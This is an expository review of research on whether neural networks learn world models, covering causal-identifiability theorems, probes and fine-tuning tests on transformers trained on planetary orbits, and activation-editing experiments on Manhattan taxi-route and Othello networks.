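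Even perfect experiments leave questions of the third kind, counterfactual ones, open. Suppose lamp X controls lamp Y, but Y shows the opposite of X at random 20 per cent of the time. Or suppose Y copies X 60 per cent of the time, is stuck on for 20 per cent and is stuck off for 20 per cent. In both cases Y matches X 80 per cent of the time, whether we switch X on or off, so no experiment on X can tell them apart. But if both lamps are on, the first case implies that Y would have been off had X been off, while the second gives a 25 per cent chance (0.2/0.8) that Y would have been on anyway. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) notes that, similarly, we can't treat patients and then see how the same patients would have done without the drug.

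More computing power doesn't help identify the wiring, but assumptions can. If we know that a lamp can't respond before its cause changes, and Y always changes a second after X, we can rule out that Y drives X. If a neural network is trained on the lamps' record, its training loss doesn't favour the right wiring, but it could still learn that wiring through its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. The theorem is also less discouraging for language models than it may seem, because text includes reports of experiments and so isn't a purely passive record.

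### Agents that cope with many changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) reason from an agent's performance to what its behaviour must contain. Their agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

They then change the environment by what they call local interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable regardless of the values of other variables. The changes can also be mixtures, which apply one of several interventions with known probabilities. The agent knows what the change is but can't retrain.

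If the agent has zero regret under every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph (which variables directly affect which) and all the probabilities, for every variable that influences the score. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with the causal model can compute the best decision after any of these changes.

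The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent scores 1 for guessing correctly whether lamp Y is on, without seeing either lamp. We tell it that someone will force X on with probability q, and will otherwise force Y off. If p is the chance that Y is on when X is forced on, then Y will be on with probability qp, and the best agent switches its guess from "off" to "on" when qp passes one half. If X drives Y, p is 0.8 and the agent switches at q = 0.625. If Y drives X, p is 0.5 and the agent doesn't switch before q reaches 1. We can therefore tell which lamp drives the other from the agent's guesses alone.

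An imperfect agent may switch guesses too early or too late. If we allow a regret of 0.1, the agent may make the worse guess whenever the expected scores of the two guesses are within 0.1 of each other. The switch can then come anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69 if X drives Y, and from 0.9 upwards if Y drives X. The two ranges meet at a regret of about 0.23, and beyond that the agent's guesses may not show which variable drives the other.

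Richens and Everitt tested a version of this on 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables. They found the right direction of causation about 90 per cent of the time, even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected score between the two decisions. They simulated the agent by computing the best decision and letting it err at random within that bound, so the experiment tests the method but not any trained network.

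The theorem covers pure predictors, because a prediction is a decision that doesn't affect the world. The ellipse-fitter doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, because its regret is large after a push. The gravity-computing predictor with GM fixed at 1 doesn't satisfy it either, because its regret is large when the sun's mass changes.

It would be hard to show that any large network satisfies the theorem's premise. A binary variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, flip it, force it on or force it off. Twenty such variables allow 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, not counting mixtures of interventions. A skin-lesion classifier that stayed accurate when every photograph contained a ruler would have passed one test of this kind. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't establish how much.

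Regret is also difficult to measure, because it compares the agent's decisions with the best possible ones after each change, and working out the best ones generally takes a causal model. This weakens the paper's suggestion that scientists could extract causal models from networks that control systems nobody understands. They would need evidence that the network's regret is low, a list of the system's variables, the scoring rule, and a way to intervene on variables they may not be able to observe. These requirements are easy to meet with two lamps, but nobody has a list of variables for everything a language model writes about.

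One might object that the premise almost contains the conclusion, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must have causal information. Richens and Everitt reply that we can recover how hidden variables affect one another by observing only the agent's decision. That is a real mathematical achievement, but the objection is right in practice, because the theorem ties robustness to causal knowledge without giving us a reason to think that a particular network has either.

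Later work relaxes two of the original theorem's premises. The theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, which rules out most control problems. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequences of decisions in 2025, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). The 2026 paper studies agents that don't know which environment they are in and have to infer it from experience, so any information about the world must be in their memory.

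### Agents that reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough long tasks, with varying goals in a fixed environment, must have a world model. A world model here is an approximation to the transition probabilities, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The result rules out, for such agents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one.

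A hypothetical robot faces a sticky door that opens 30 per cent of the time when pushed. The robot presses one of two buttons, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed left and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed right and the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so a perfect robot presses right when k = 2 and left when k = 3. It would switch between those two values only if the door opened between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, it switches to left at k = 30, and the range narrows to between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent.

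We can repeat this for every state, action and outcome. For an agent whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, on goals with up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps in the goal (n) | Largest error for an event with p = 0.3 | Largest error for an event with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
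| 10 | 0.23 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |

Even at 1,000 steps, the possible error for the rare event is larger than the event's probability. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard while its behaviour carries almost no information about rare events, which may be the ones that matter once conditions change.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If an agent must reach every goal with its next action, it only needs to pick the best action, which it can do without knowing how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough bound on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

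They tested recovery in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, so the method seems to work even for agents that are good only on average. Because these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, the experiment confirms that a model can be recovered from behaviour but doesn't test whether agents built without one acquire it.

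The proof also assumes that the agent never randomises and that it completely observes a finite world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the restrictions on randomising and on what the agent observes, and requires competence at far fewer goals. For randomising agents, however, the failure rate δ must be below one half. This limit is needed because, in the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose its button and then pushes the door as required succeeds half the time whatever k is. That is always at least half the best possible rate, and the robot achieves it with no information about how often the door opens. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the claim by Richens and colleagues that even a high failure rate implies an accurate model doesn't apply to them.

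The failure rate is as hard to check as regret was. Near the switch, the best possible success rate is close to 50 per cent, so a robot that succeeds half the time might be choosing as well as possible or choosing at random. To tell which, a researcher would already have to know how often the door opens, which is what they were trying to learn from the robot's choices.

The model recovered here is also weaker than a causal one. If lamps X and Y together make up the state, you generally can't tell from their transition probabilities whether X affects Y or Y affects X within one time step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The theorem doesn't apply to the planet predictors, because they pursue no goals.

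### What "contains a model" means

In both sets of theorems, an agent contains a model if someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. Ptolemy's astronomy contained the proportions of the solar system in this sense, but no part of it used them as proportions. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would also contain a model in this sense, although Li and colleagues wanted their definition to exclude lookup tables.

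In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state. Even a device that always does the same thing satisfies this condition. The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires much more, because the recovered model has to predict what the environment will do.

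It still doesn't establish how the network stores the model or whether the network uses it to plan, as they acknowledge. They do infer that the activations must encode the model, since the activations produce the choices. This is true of the network as a whole, but recovering the model takes many runs with many goals. The activations in any one run need to carry only enough information for that run's choice, so a probe may not find a complete model in any single run.

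Richens and colleagues also warn that interpretability research risks circular reasoning when it relies on activation interventions. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt correctly when its encoded state changes already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning applies to researchers who take correct adaptation for granted. A researcher who changes the activations and measures what happens is testing that assumption, and may find that the network does not adapt correctly.

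### When training favours the true variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask what a network will represent internally. They assume that hidden variables generate the data and can be recovered from it. A network learns the world model if its representation recovers those variables, up to some simple transformation.

Accuracy alone can't guarantee that a network represents the true hidden variables. For example, two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, might each be +1 or −1 at random. A network could represent z₁ and z₂, or it could represent z₁ and the product z₁z₂. Both pairs carry the same information, because multiplying z₁ by z₁z₂ gives z₂. Statisticians call such hidden variables unidentifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

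Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that networks are biased toward simple solutions. They measure a computation's complexity by adding up the degrees of its stages, where a function's degree is the largest number of variables it multiplies together. With a single task, a direct route from input to answer is never more complex than a route through the hidden variables, so a bias toward simplicity does not favor representing them. With many tasks, a shared representation of the hidden variables can be less complex in total than a separate direct route for each task.

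The best representation depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the tasks are to output z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂. These have degrees 1, 1 and 2 when computed from the true variables, and degrees 1, 2 and 1 when computed from z₁ and z₁z₂. Both sets add up to 4. If the tasks for z₁ and z₂ come up twice as often as the task for the product, the total degree is 6 for the true variables and 7 for the alternative. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every adequate representation is equally good on average. They also prove that if simple tasks are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the true variables, except that it may reorder them or flip their signs.

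They also prove that this can matter out-of-distribution. In their setting, training covers only cases in which few of the hidden variables are −1. For tasks that the true variables make much simpler, a solution that uses those variables is perfect on the full range of cases. The simplest direct solution is also perfect in training, but its mean squared error on the full range is above 1. A network that always output 0 would have an error of exactly 1, because the answers are all +1 or −1.

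The assumptions are strong. Real training only approximates a preference for low degree, and the proof needs some tasks whose answer is one of the hidden variables, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that such tasks are often unnecessary. The network's architecture also has to suit the tasks. Standard networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and these fit curves such as x² well only inside the training range. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of these units with ones that either square their input or leave it unchanged, and the networks extended polynomials much better. A similar change to a transformer lowered its errors on thrown and colliding objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions of the transformer had almost no error in training.

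Zhang and colleagues assume no causal structure among the hidden variables, so the theorem guarantees only that a network encodes those variables, not that it models how they affect one another. If the variables were the two lamps, a network could represent X and Y exactly and have nothing inside it that corresponds to the wire between them.

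## Reading physical quantities out of networks trained on planetary orbits

Researchers can check these ideas on networks trained on simulated orbits, where they know both the state of the system and the law that governs it. In 2025 and 2026, three groups tested whether such networks had learned Newtonian mechanics and reached different conclusions. Vafa and colleagues found that their network had not. Liu and colleagues found that a network can learn Newtonian mechanics if it sees very little of the past. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argued that an ordinary network learns it without that restriction and that the earlier test had destroyed the evidence.

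### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded every body's coordinates at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), so that a transformer could predict positions as a language model predicts words. The data came to 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. Their network, with 109 million parameters, predicted positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

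They tested how this network extends a new pattern from a few examples, which depends on its inductive bias. They did not look inside the network. If it had learned mechanics, it should easily learn new quantities that depend on positions, velocities and masses.

The test is easiest to follow in a toy world that they also used. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. A network learns to predict the next step, and then the test begins:

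1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences of steps, label each with the label of the position where the walker ends up, and fine-tune the network on them, which means continuing its training on this new task.
3. Ask the fine-tuned network to label other sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2, so the network should always give them the same label. The sequence "right, right" ends at position 3, so over many rounds its label should match theirs only about half the time.

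Let φ(x) be the state after sequence x, let m_D(x) be the label that the network predicts after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let **1**(a, b) be 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. The two scores are averages over datasets and pairs of sequences:

R-IB = E[**1**(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[**1**(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB measures whether the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between sequences that end in different states. Both are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label would score perfectly on R-IB without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

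Two orbits almost never share exactly the same state, so the orbital version compares degrees of similarity. The labels are random linear functions of the state, and the network is compared with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as input. Inputs that get similar answers from the oracle should get similar answers from the network. But the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

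### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for the planets of our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the network's answers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five random samples of systems produced five different formulas, among them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search on the oracle's answers found Newton's law all five times.

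These formulas are weak evidence that the network applies five different laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the network's predictions are bad enough, it may return a different one for each sample. The safer conclusion is that the fine-tuned network predicts force badly.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving each planet's mass directly. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on that mass, so the network had to infer the mass from two labelled forces per test system. This doesn't explain all of the failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths reveal both masses, and the search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. That force at least weakens with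 distance, but far too quickly.

### Legal moves instead of boards

The other tests suggest what a network might learn instead of the state. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves, and the transformers' top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They compared each trained transformer with one that started the test from random constants.

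| Transformer | Respects state (R-IB) | Distinguishes state (D-IB) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-position line, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five-position line, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello games did not help the transformer respect the board and made it worse at distinguishing boards. Networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a running summary did better on the line task. One of these, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

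The networks were worse at distinguishing states that allow the same next moves. The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal next moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The same pattern appeared on the line, where the three middle positions all allow the same steps. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

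We might expect this from training on next moves. A transformer can reread the whole game at every turn, so at any moment it needs to compute only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, and it can recalculate the rest later.

However, a low score doesn't show that a model lacks information about the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned transformers to identify which player had more tiles. The one first trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, and the one without that training 75.4 per cent. Training on games had therefore produced something useful about the board that the random-label test did not detect. The random-label test was also narrow, since it used only ten-move openings that were rearrangements of one another.

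### Two positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released, which represents each of 7,000 coordinate bins by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The embeddings start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. A linear probe for a bin's coordinate reached an R² of only 0.86. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, so the probe's typical error is √0.14 × 28.9 = 10.8 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces.

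That claim is too strong. The network predicts positions much more precisely than this, so it must distinguish nearby bins in a way the linear probe misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map nonlinearly.

Rounding may be a more serious obstacle. In one week, the Sun's gravity moves the Earth about 0.0145 AU from where it would be if it repeated its last step, and each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. A predictor that relies on the last two rounded positions can therefore get the velocity wrong by about as much as gravity changes it in a week. A network trained on these data can predict better by fitting a curve through a long history, which averages out the rounding errors.

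Liu and colleagues measured how the map improves with training on a simpler problem, a point that oscillates along a line. With D training tokens and V bins, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The researchers then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. The network uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so with continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best amount of noise, it predicted better than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of data.

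Finally they varied the context, the number of past positions that the network can see. They trained on single planets with GM = 1 and probed for the force and for the shape of the ellipse: the lengths of its axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. These are the best R² values from any layer:

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

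Between these extremes, as the context grew, the force gradually became harder to read out of the network and the ellipse became easier. Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network is Newtonian and the long-context one is Keplerian.

The long-context network also predicted more accurately over many steps. Noise in a single position has little effect on an ellipse fitted to a hundred points, but a large effect on a velocity calculated from two. Training for accuracy therefore favours the network that fits ellipses unless the designer restricts the network's input. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they don't test this, though pushing the planet would have been a simple way to do so.

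### The frozen network

Internò and colleagues object to measuring a network by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning can change every parameter and leave the researcher studying a different network from the one that learned the orbits. They froze a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on orbits and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They then tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range.

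| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the parameters in the deeper layers by about 10 per cent, and the activations there then bore little resemblance to the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while the best correlations with mass stayed the same.

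Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network knew before the test. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated a supernova poorly after training. Linear probes on the frozen networks could hardly recover the gas's internal energy, with a correlation of at most about 0.2 and an average error of around 140 per cent. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71 and the error 18 per cent. Someone who saw only the second result would credit the original network with knowledge it acquired during the test. This contrast is the paper's most convincing result. Comparing with untrained networks, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, would help guard against the mistake, because an untrained network might improve just as much.

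The paper's explanation of the orbital failure is less convincing. Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass. That is true of the test on our solar system, but the five strange laws came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Internò and colleagues also report a fine-tuning learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001. Vafa's group found that 0.0002 worked best in the solar-system test and tried nothing above 0.0005. The larger steps may have damaged the model more than fine-tuning did in the original test.

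Nor did Internò and colleagues recover Newton's law from the probe. A symbolic regression on its output gave, as the best of seven candidates,

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…).

The paper calls the first term, 0.1/r², "recovered physics" and the second, which includes a sine, "residual noise", but it does not give the sine's argument. A sine can take any value from −1 to 1, while 0.1/r² is 0.1 at r = 1 and only 0.001 at r = 10. Unless the sine is tiny, it contributes more to the predicted force than the inverse-square term does at most distances. The inverse-square term also leaves out both masses, although the second term does involve the star's mass. Another candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. The probe's correlation of 0.91 is much better evidence than any of these formulas.

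### Why a readable force proves little

Liu and colleagues treat a force readable at an R² of 0.9 as a partial failure, comparing it with the 0.999 achieved with a short context. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 as a success, comparing it with the 0.45 available from raw inputs. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.91² ≈ 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu's group considers a partial failure. The experiments differ, and Internò's group used harder test data, but most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.

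Neither comparison shows whether the network uses the force to make its predictions. In Liu's data, the force is −**r**/|**r**|³, which depends only on the planet's current position. The semi-major axis is 1/(2/r − v²), which depends on the planet's distance r and speed v. A network that encodes position and velocity therefore has enough information to determine both the force and the ellipse. Its nonlinear layers may make either one linearly readable as a by-product, whichever method it uses to predict.

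There is an even simpler way for a probe to find the force. If Δt is the time between positions, then

**F**(t) ≈ [**r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt)] / Δt².

The right-hand side is a linear function of the two latest positions and the next one. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with Δt = 0.2, as in Liu's data, it gives a force of 0.997, where the true value is 1. So if a network predicts the next position accurately, and one layer carries both that prediction and the two latest positions, a linear probe can read the force from that layer. This is true of the ellipse-fitter too. The approximation gets worse when a planet passes quickly near its sun, which may partly explain why the long-context network scored only 0.9.

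Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition excludes quantities that a simple function can compute from the input alone or from the output alone. It does not exclude this case, because here the simple function needs both.

Later work also suggests that the frozen-network result depends on the set-up. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on 100,000 orbits, a hundredth of the number in the earlier studies. Linear probes on four frozen versions of the network barely recovered the planet's acceleration, with errors about 99 per cent as large as those from always answering zero. The stars in this data are light and the coordinates are rounded into bins, so on most orbits gravity moves a planet by much less than one bin per step. This makes the result less surprising, but the result still shows that a transformer trained on orbits does not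 always end up with a force that linear probes can read.

Christou and colleagues also trained some networks to output a physical quantity as well as predict positions. Training them to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the mean squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². Training them to output the force raised it to 4.88 AU², although the three training runs varied so much that the increase may be due to chance. Training a network to output the force evidently does not ensure that it uses the force to predict positions.

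### Controls for probes

A probe can score well for several reasons unrelated to what the network learned in training, and researchers need a separate control for each.

In a control task, a second probe is trained on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the probe for force, the force score mainly reflects how flexible the probe is.

The quantity a probe reads from a network may already be easy to read from the raw input. A fair test of this needs a raw-input baseline with the same information and the same form as the probe. In one of the fluid tests by Internò and colleagues, a simulation of a turbulent layer of gas, the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over a grid, and the pressure is one of the inputs. A linear formula should therefore get the energy almost exactly right without any network. Yet their raw-input baseline had a correlation of only 0.32, while the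 probe on the network reached 0.83. The baseline probably failed because it had to fit about 65,000 weights, one for each value at each grid point, while the probe applied the same few weights at every point. For orbits, the baseline should be given several past positions, since velocity can't be calculated from a single position.

**Untrained networks.** A linear probe can read a quantity from a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), two of whom also worked on the frozen-network paper, argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the usual linear-probe test is too permissive. They draw on a known result that a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough network with random constants. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a random network about 100 units wide was as readable as a trained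 one. They also probed an image network for object positions. The trained network scored an R² of 0.88 and an untrained one 0.33, but tuning the probe's settings properly doubled the untrained score to 0.66.

They also propose running the probe in reverse, to see how much of the variation in the activations the quantity predicts. In the image network, the objects' positions predicted 18 per cent of this variation after training and 2 per cent before. This separates the trained network from the untrained one much more clearly than the ordinary probe does. A low reverse score can still mislead, because a network may depend on a signal that makes up only a small part of its activity.

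A probe may rely on a correlation that holds only in its training data. Internò and colleagues tested for this with orbits from outside the training range. Their probe did well on most planets in our solar system, but its output had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the force on Venus. Researchers should choose which layer to probe before looking at the test results. Internò's group chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which probably made the final score somewhat too high.

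On an elongated orbit, a planet spends most of its time far from its star, so the force points in roughly the same direction for much of the orbit. On one such orbit, the forces predicted by Christou and colleagues' network had an average alignment of 0.37 with the true forces, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced every prediction with the same constant, the network's average force, the alignment rose to 0.39.

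Liu and colleagues don't report how well the force can be read from the raw inputs or from an untrained network. The raw-input baseline matters most for their long-context network, because the force one step earlier is already a linear function of three past positions. Internò and colleagues report a raw-input baseline and tests on unfamiliar data, but no untrained-network baseline or control task.

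### Does the network use the force?

None of the three groups tested this by changing activations. Vafa and colleagues changed the network's weights by fine-tuning, and the other two groups read the activations without altering them. All three could therefore be right about what they measured. A network may encode the force without using it to predict positions or learn a new task.

Experiments on other small transformers show that a network can encode information without relying on it much. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth from the network's activations, but removing that information had little effect on its accuracy.

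Researchers have also found networks that do use a physical parameter. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies transformers that predict the next value of simple equations with an adjustable parameter. The experimenters ran a network twice on the same history with different parameter values, then copied the output of an attention layer from one run into the other. For one equation, copying a single layer's output closed about 100, 97 and 59 per cent of the gap between the two predictions in three separately trained networks. As controls, they replaced activations with identical copies, which changed nothing, and tried random changes of the same size. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) reports similar causal evidence that transformers use the matrix exponential, a standard numerical method, to predict the motion of a swinging spring.

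The same approach could settle whether the names of Liu's networks describe how they compute. For a planet at r = 1, where the force is 1, a researcher could increase the encoded force by 10 per cent. If the two-position network uses the force to make its prediction, the predicted next position should move towards the sun by about 0.1 × 1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The change has to come before the layer where the next position becomes readable. After that point, the "force" that the probe finds may be partly the prediction itself, and changing it would move the output whatever method the network used.

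In the hundred-position network, the same change should have little effect, but raising the encoded semi-major axis from 1 to 1.27 should put the planet on a larger orbit. If each network responds to both changes, the names describe only which quantity is easier to read from it.

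## Intervening on networks that model a street map or a board game

The orbit studies did not establish whether a network uses the force that a probe finds in it. Researchers have studied similar questions by editing activations in networks that model the streets of Manhattan or the boards of Othello and Sudoku. These worlds are simpler, and researchers know all their rules, so they can say exactly what a network should do after an edit.

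### The map that the outputs imply

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists that give the origin, the destination and then each move as a compass direction. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers to predict the next move, one on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and the third on random walks.

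All three networks did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100 per cent of their top predictions were legal moves, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection 91, 92 and 99 per cent of the time.

A network can have a high rate of legal moves without tracking the board. If players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, with no information about the board. Two otherwise identical boards with room for four and five more discs in the first column also allow the same next moves until four more discs have been dropped there. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared long continuations. In their compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. The random-walk network passed for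 only half of the states, and the shortest-path network for a tenth.

The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a street wherever the network made a move that no real street allowed. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the street map.

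Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with another legal one. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the shortest-path network produced valid routes 8 per cent of the time and the random-walk network every time. When they replaced three quarters of the moves with the legal move the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 51 per cent of the time.

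### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations each. For every intersection, they averaged the activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave them a direction in activation space for each intersection. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

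They then tested whether the network uses this position, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the goal is one block north of intersection X and one block east of intersection T. A taxi at X should go north. The researchers subtract X's direction from the activations at layer 11 and add T's. If the network uses the encoded position, it should now choose east, although the moves in its input still lead to X. In 200 trial scenes, the network chose the correct move from T 93 per cent of the time with this edit, 8 per cent with the directions of random intersections, and never without an edit. In the full test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 per cent of intersections.

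A map also has to connect the intersections. In one test, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets. In another test, they trained probes to read from the activations where each possible move would lead. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time, even for starting points left out of their training.

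The two tests can give conflicting results. As a smaller network trained, its score on a more lenient version of the insertion test fell from 59 to 32 per cent, while its probing score rose from 72 to 83. The researchers prefer the probe because the insertion test supplies only one past position, whereas the network normally reads several. But a probe can't show that the network uses the streets it encodes, so the evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for position.

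The network carries a position forward and updates it, rather than working it out afresh from the list of moves. When the researchers erased the encoded positions at earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long, the accuracy of the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they erased the encoded moves instead, it only fell to 99.0 per cent. The planet predictor that computes gravity similarly starts from the latest state.

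The network needs more than the legal moves to get a taxi to its destination. It also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in activation space where the angle gives the direction of the goal. When they set the compass to a new bearing and let the network make up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction was typically within about 18 degrees of that bearing. When they removed the compass, the network reached 23 per cent of distant goals instead of 94, but more than 99 per cent of its moves were still legal.

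### How a good map produces illegal moves

The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, and it mostly uses only 244 of those dimensions. The directions that represent different intersections therefore overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.67. If the network writes the true position with strength w, the neighbour also registers at 0.67w. The neighbour overtakes the true position once noise closes the gap of 0.33w. At a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in one repair, this takes noise of about 170. At a strength of 244, which was typical in one group of failures, it takes only 81.

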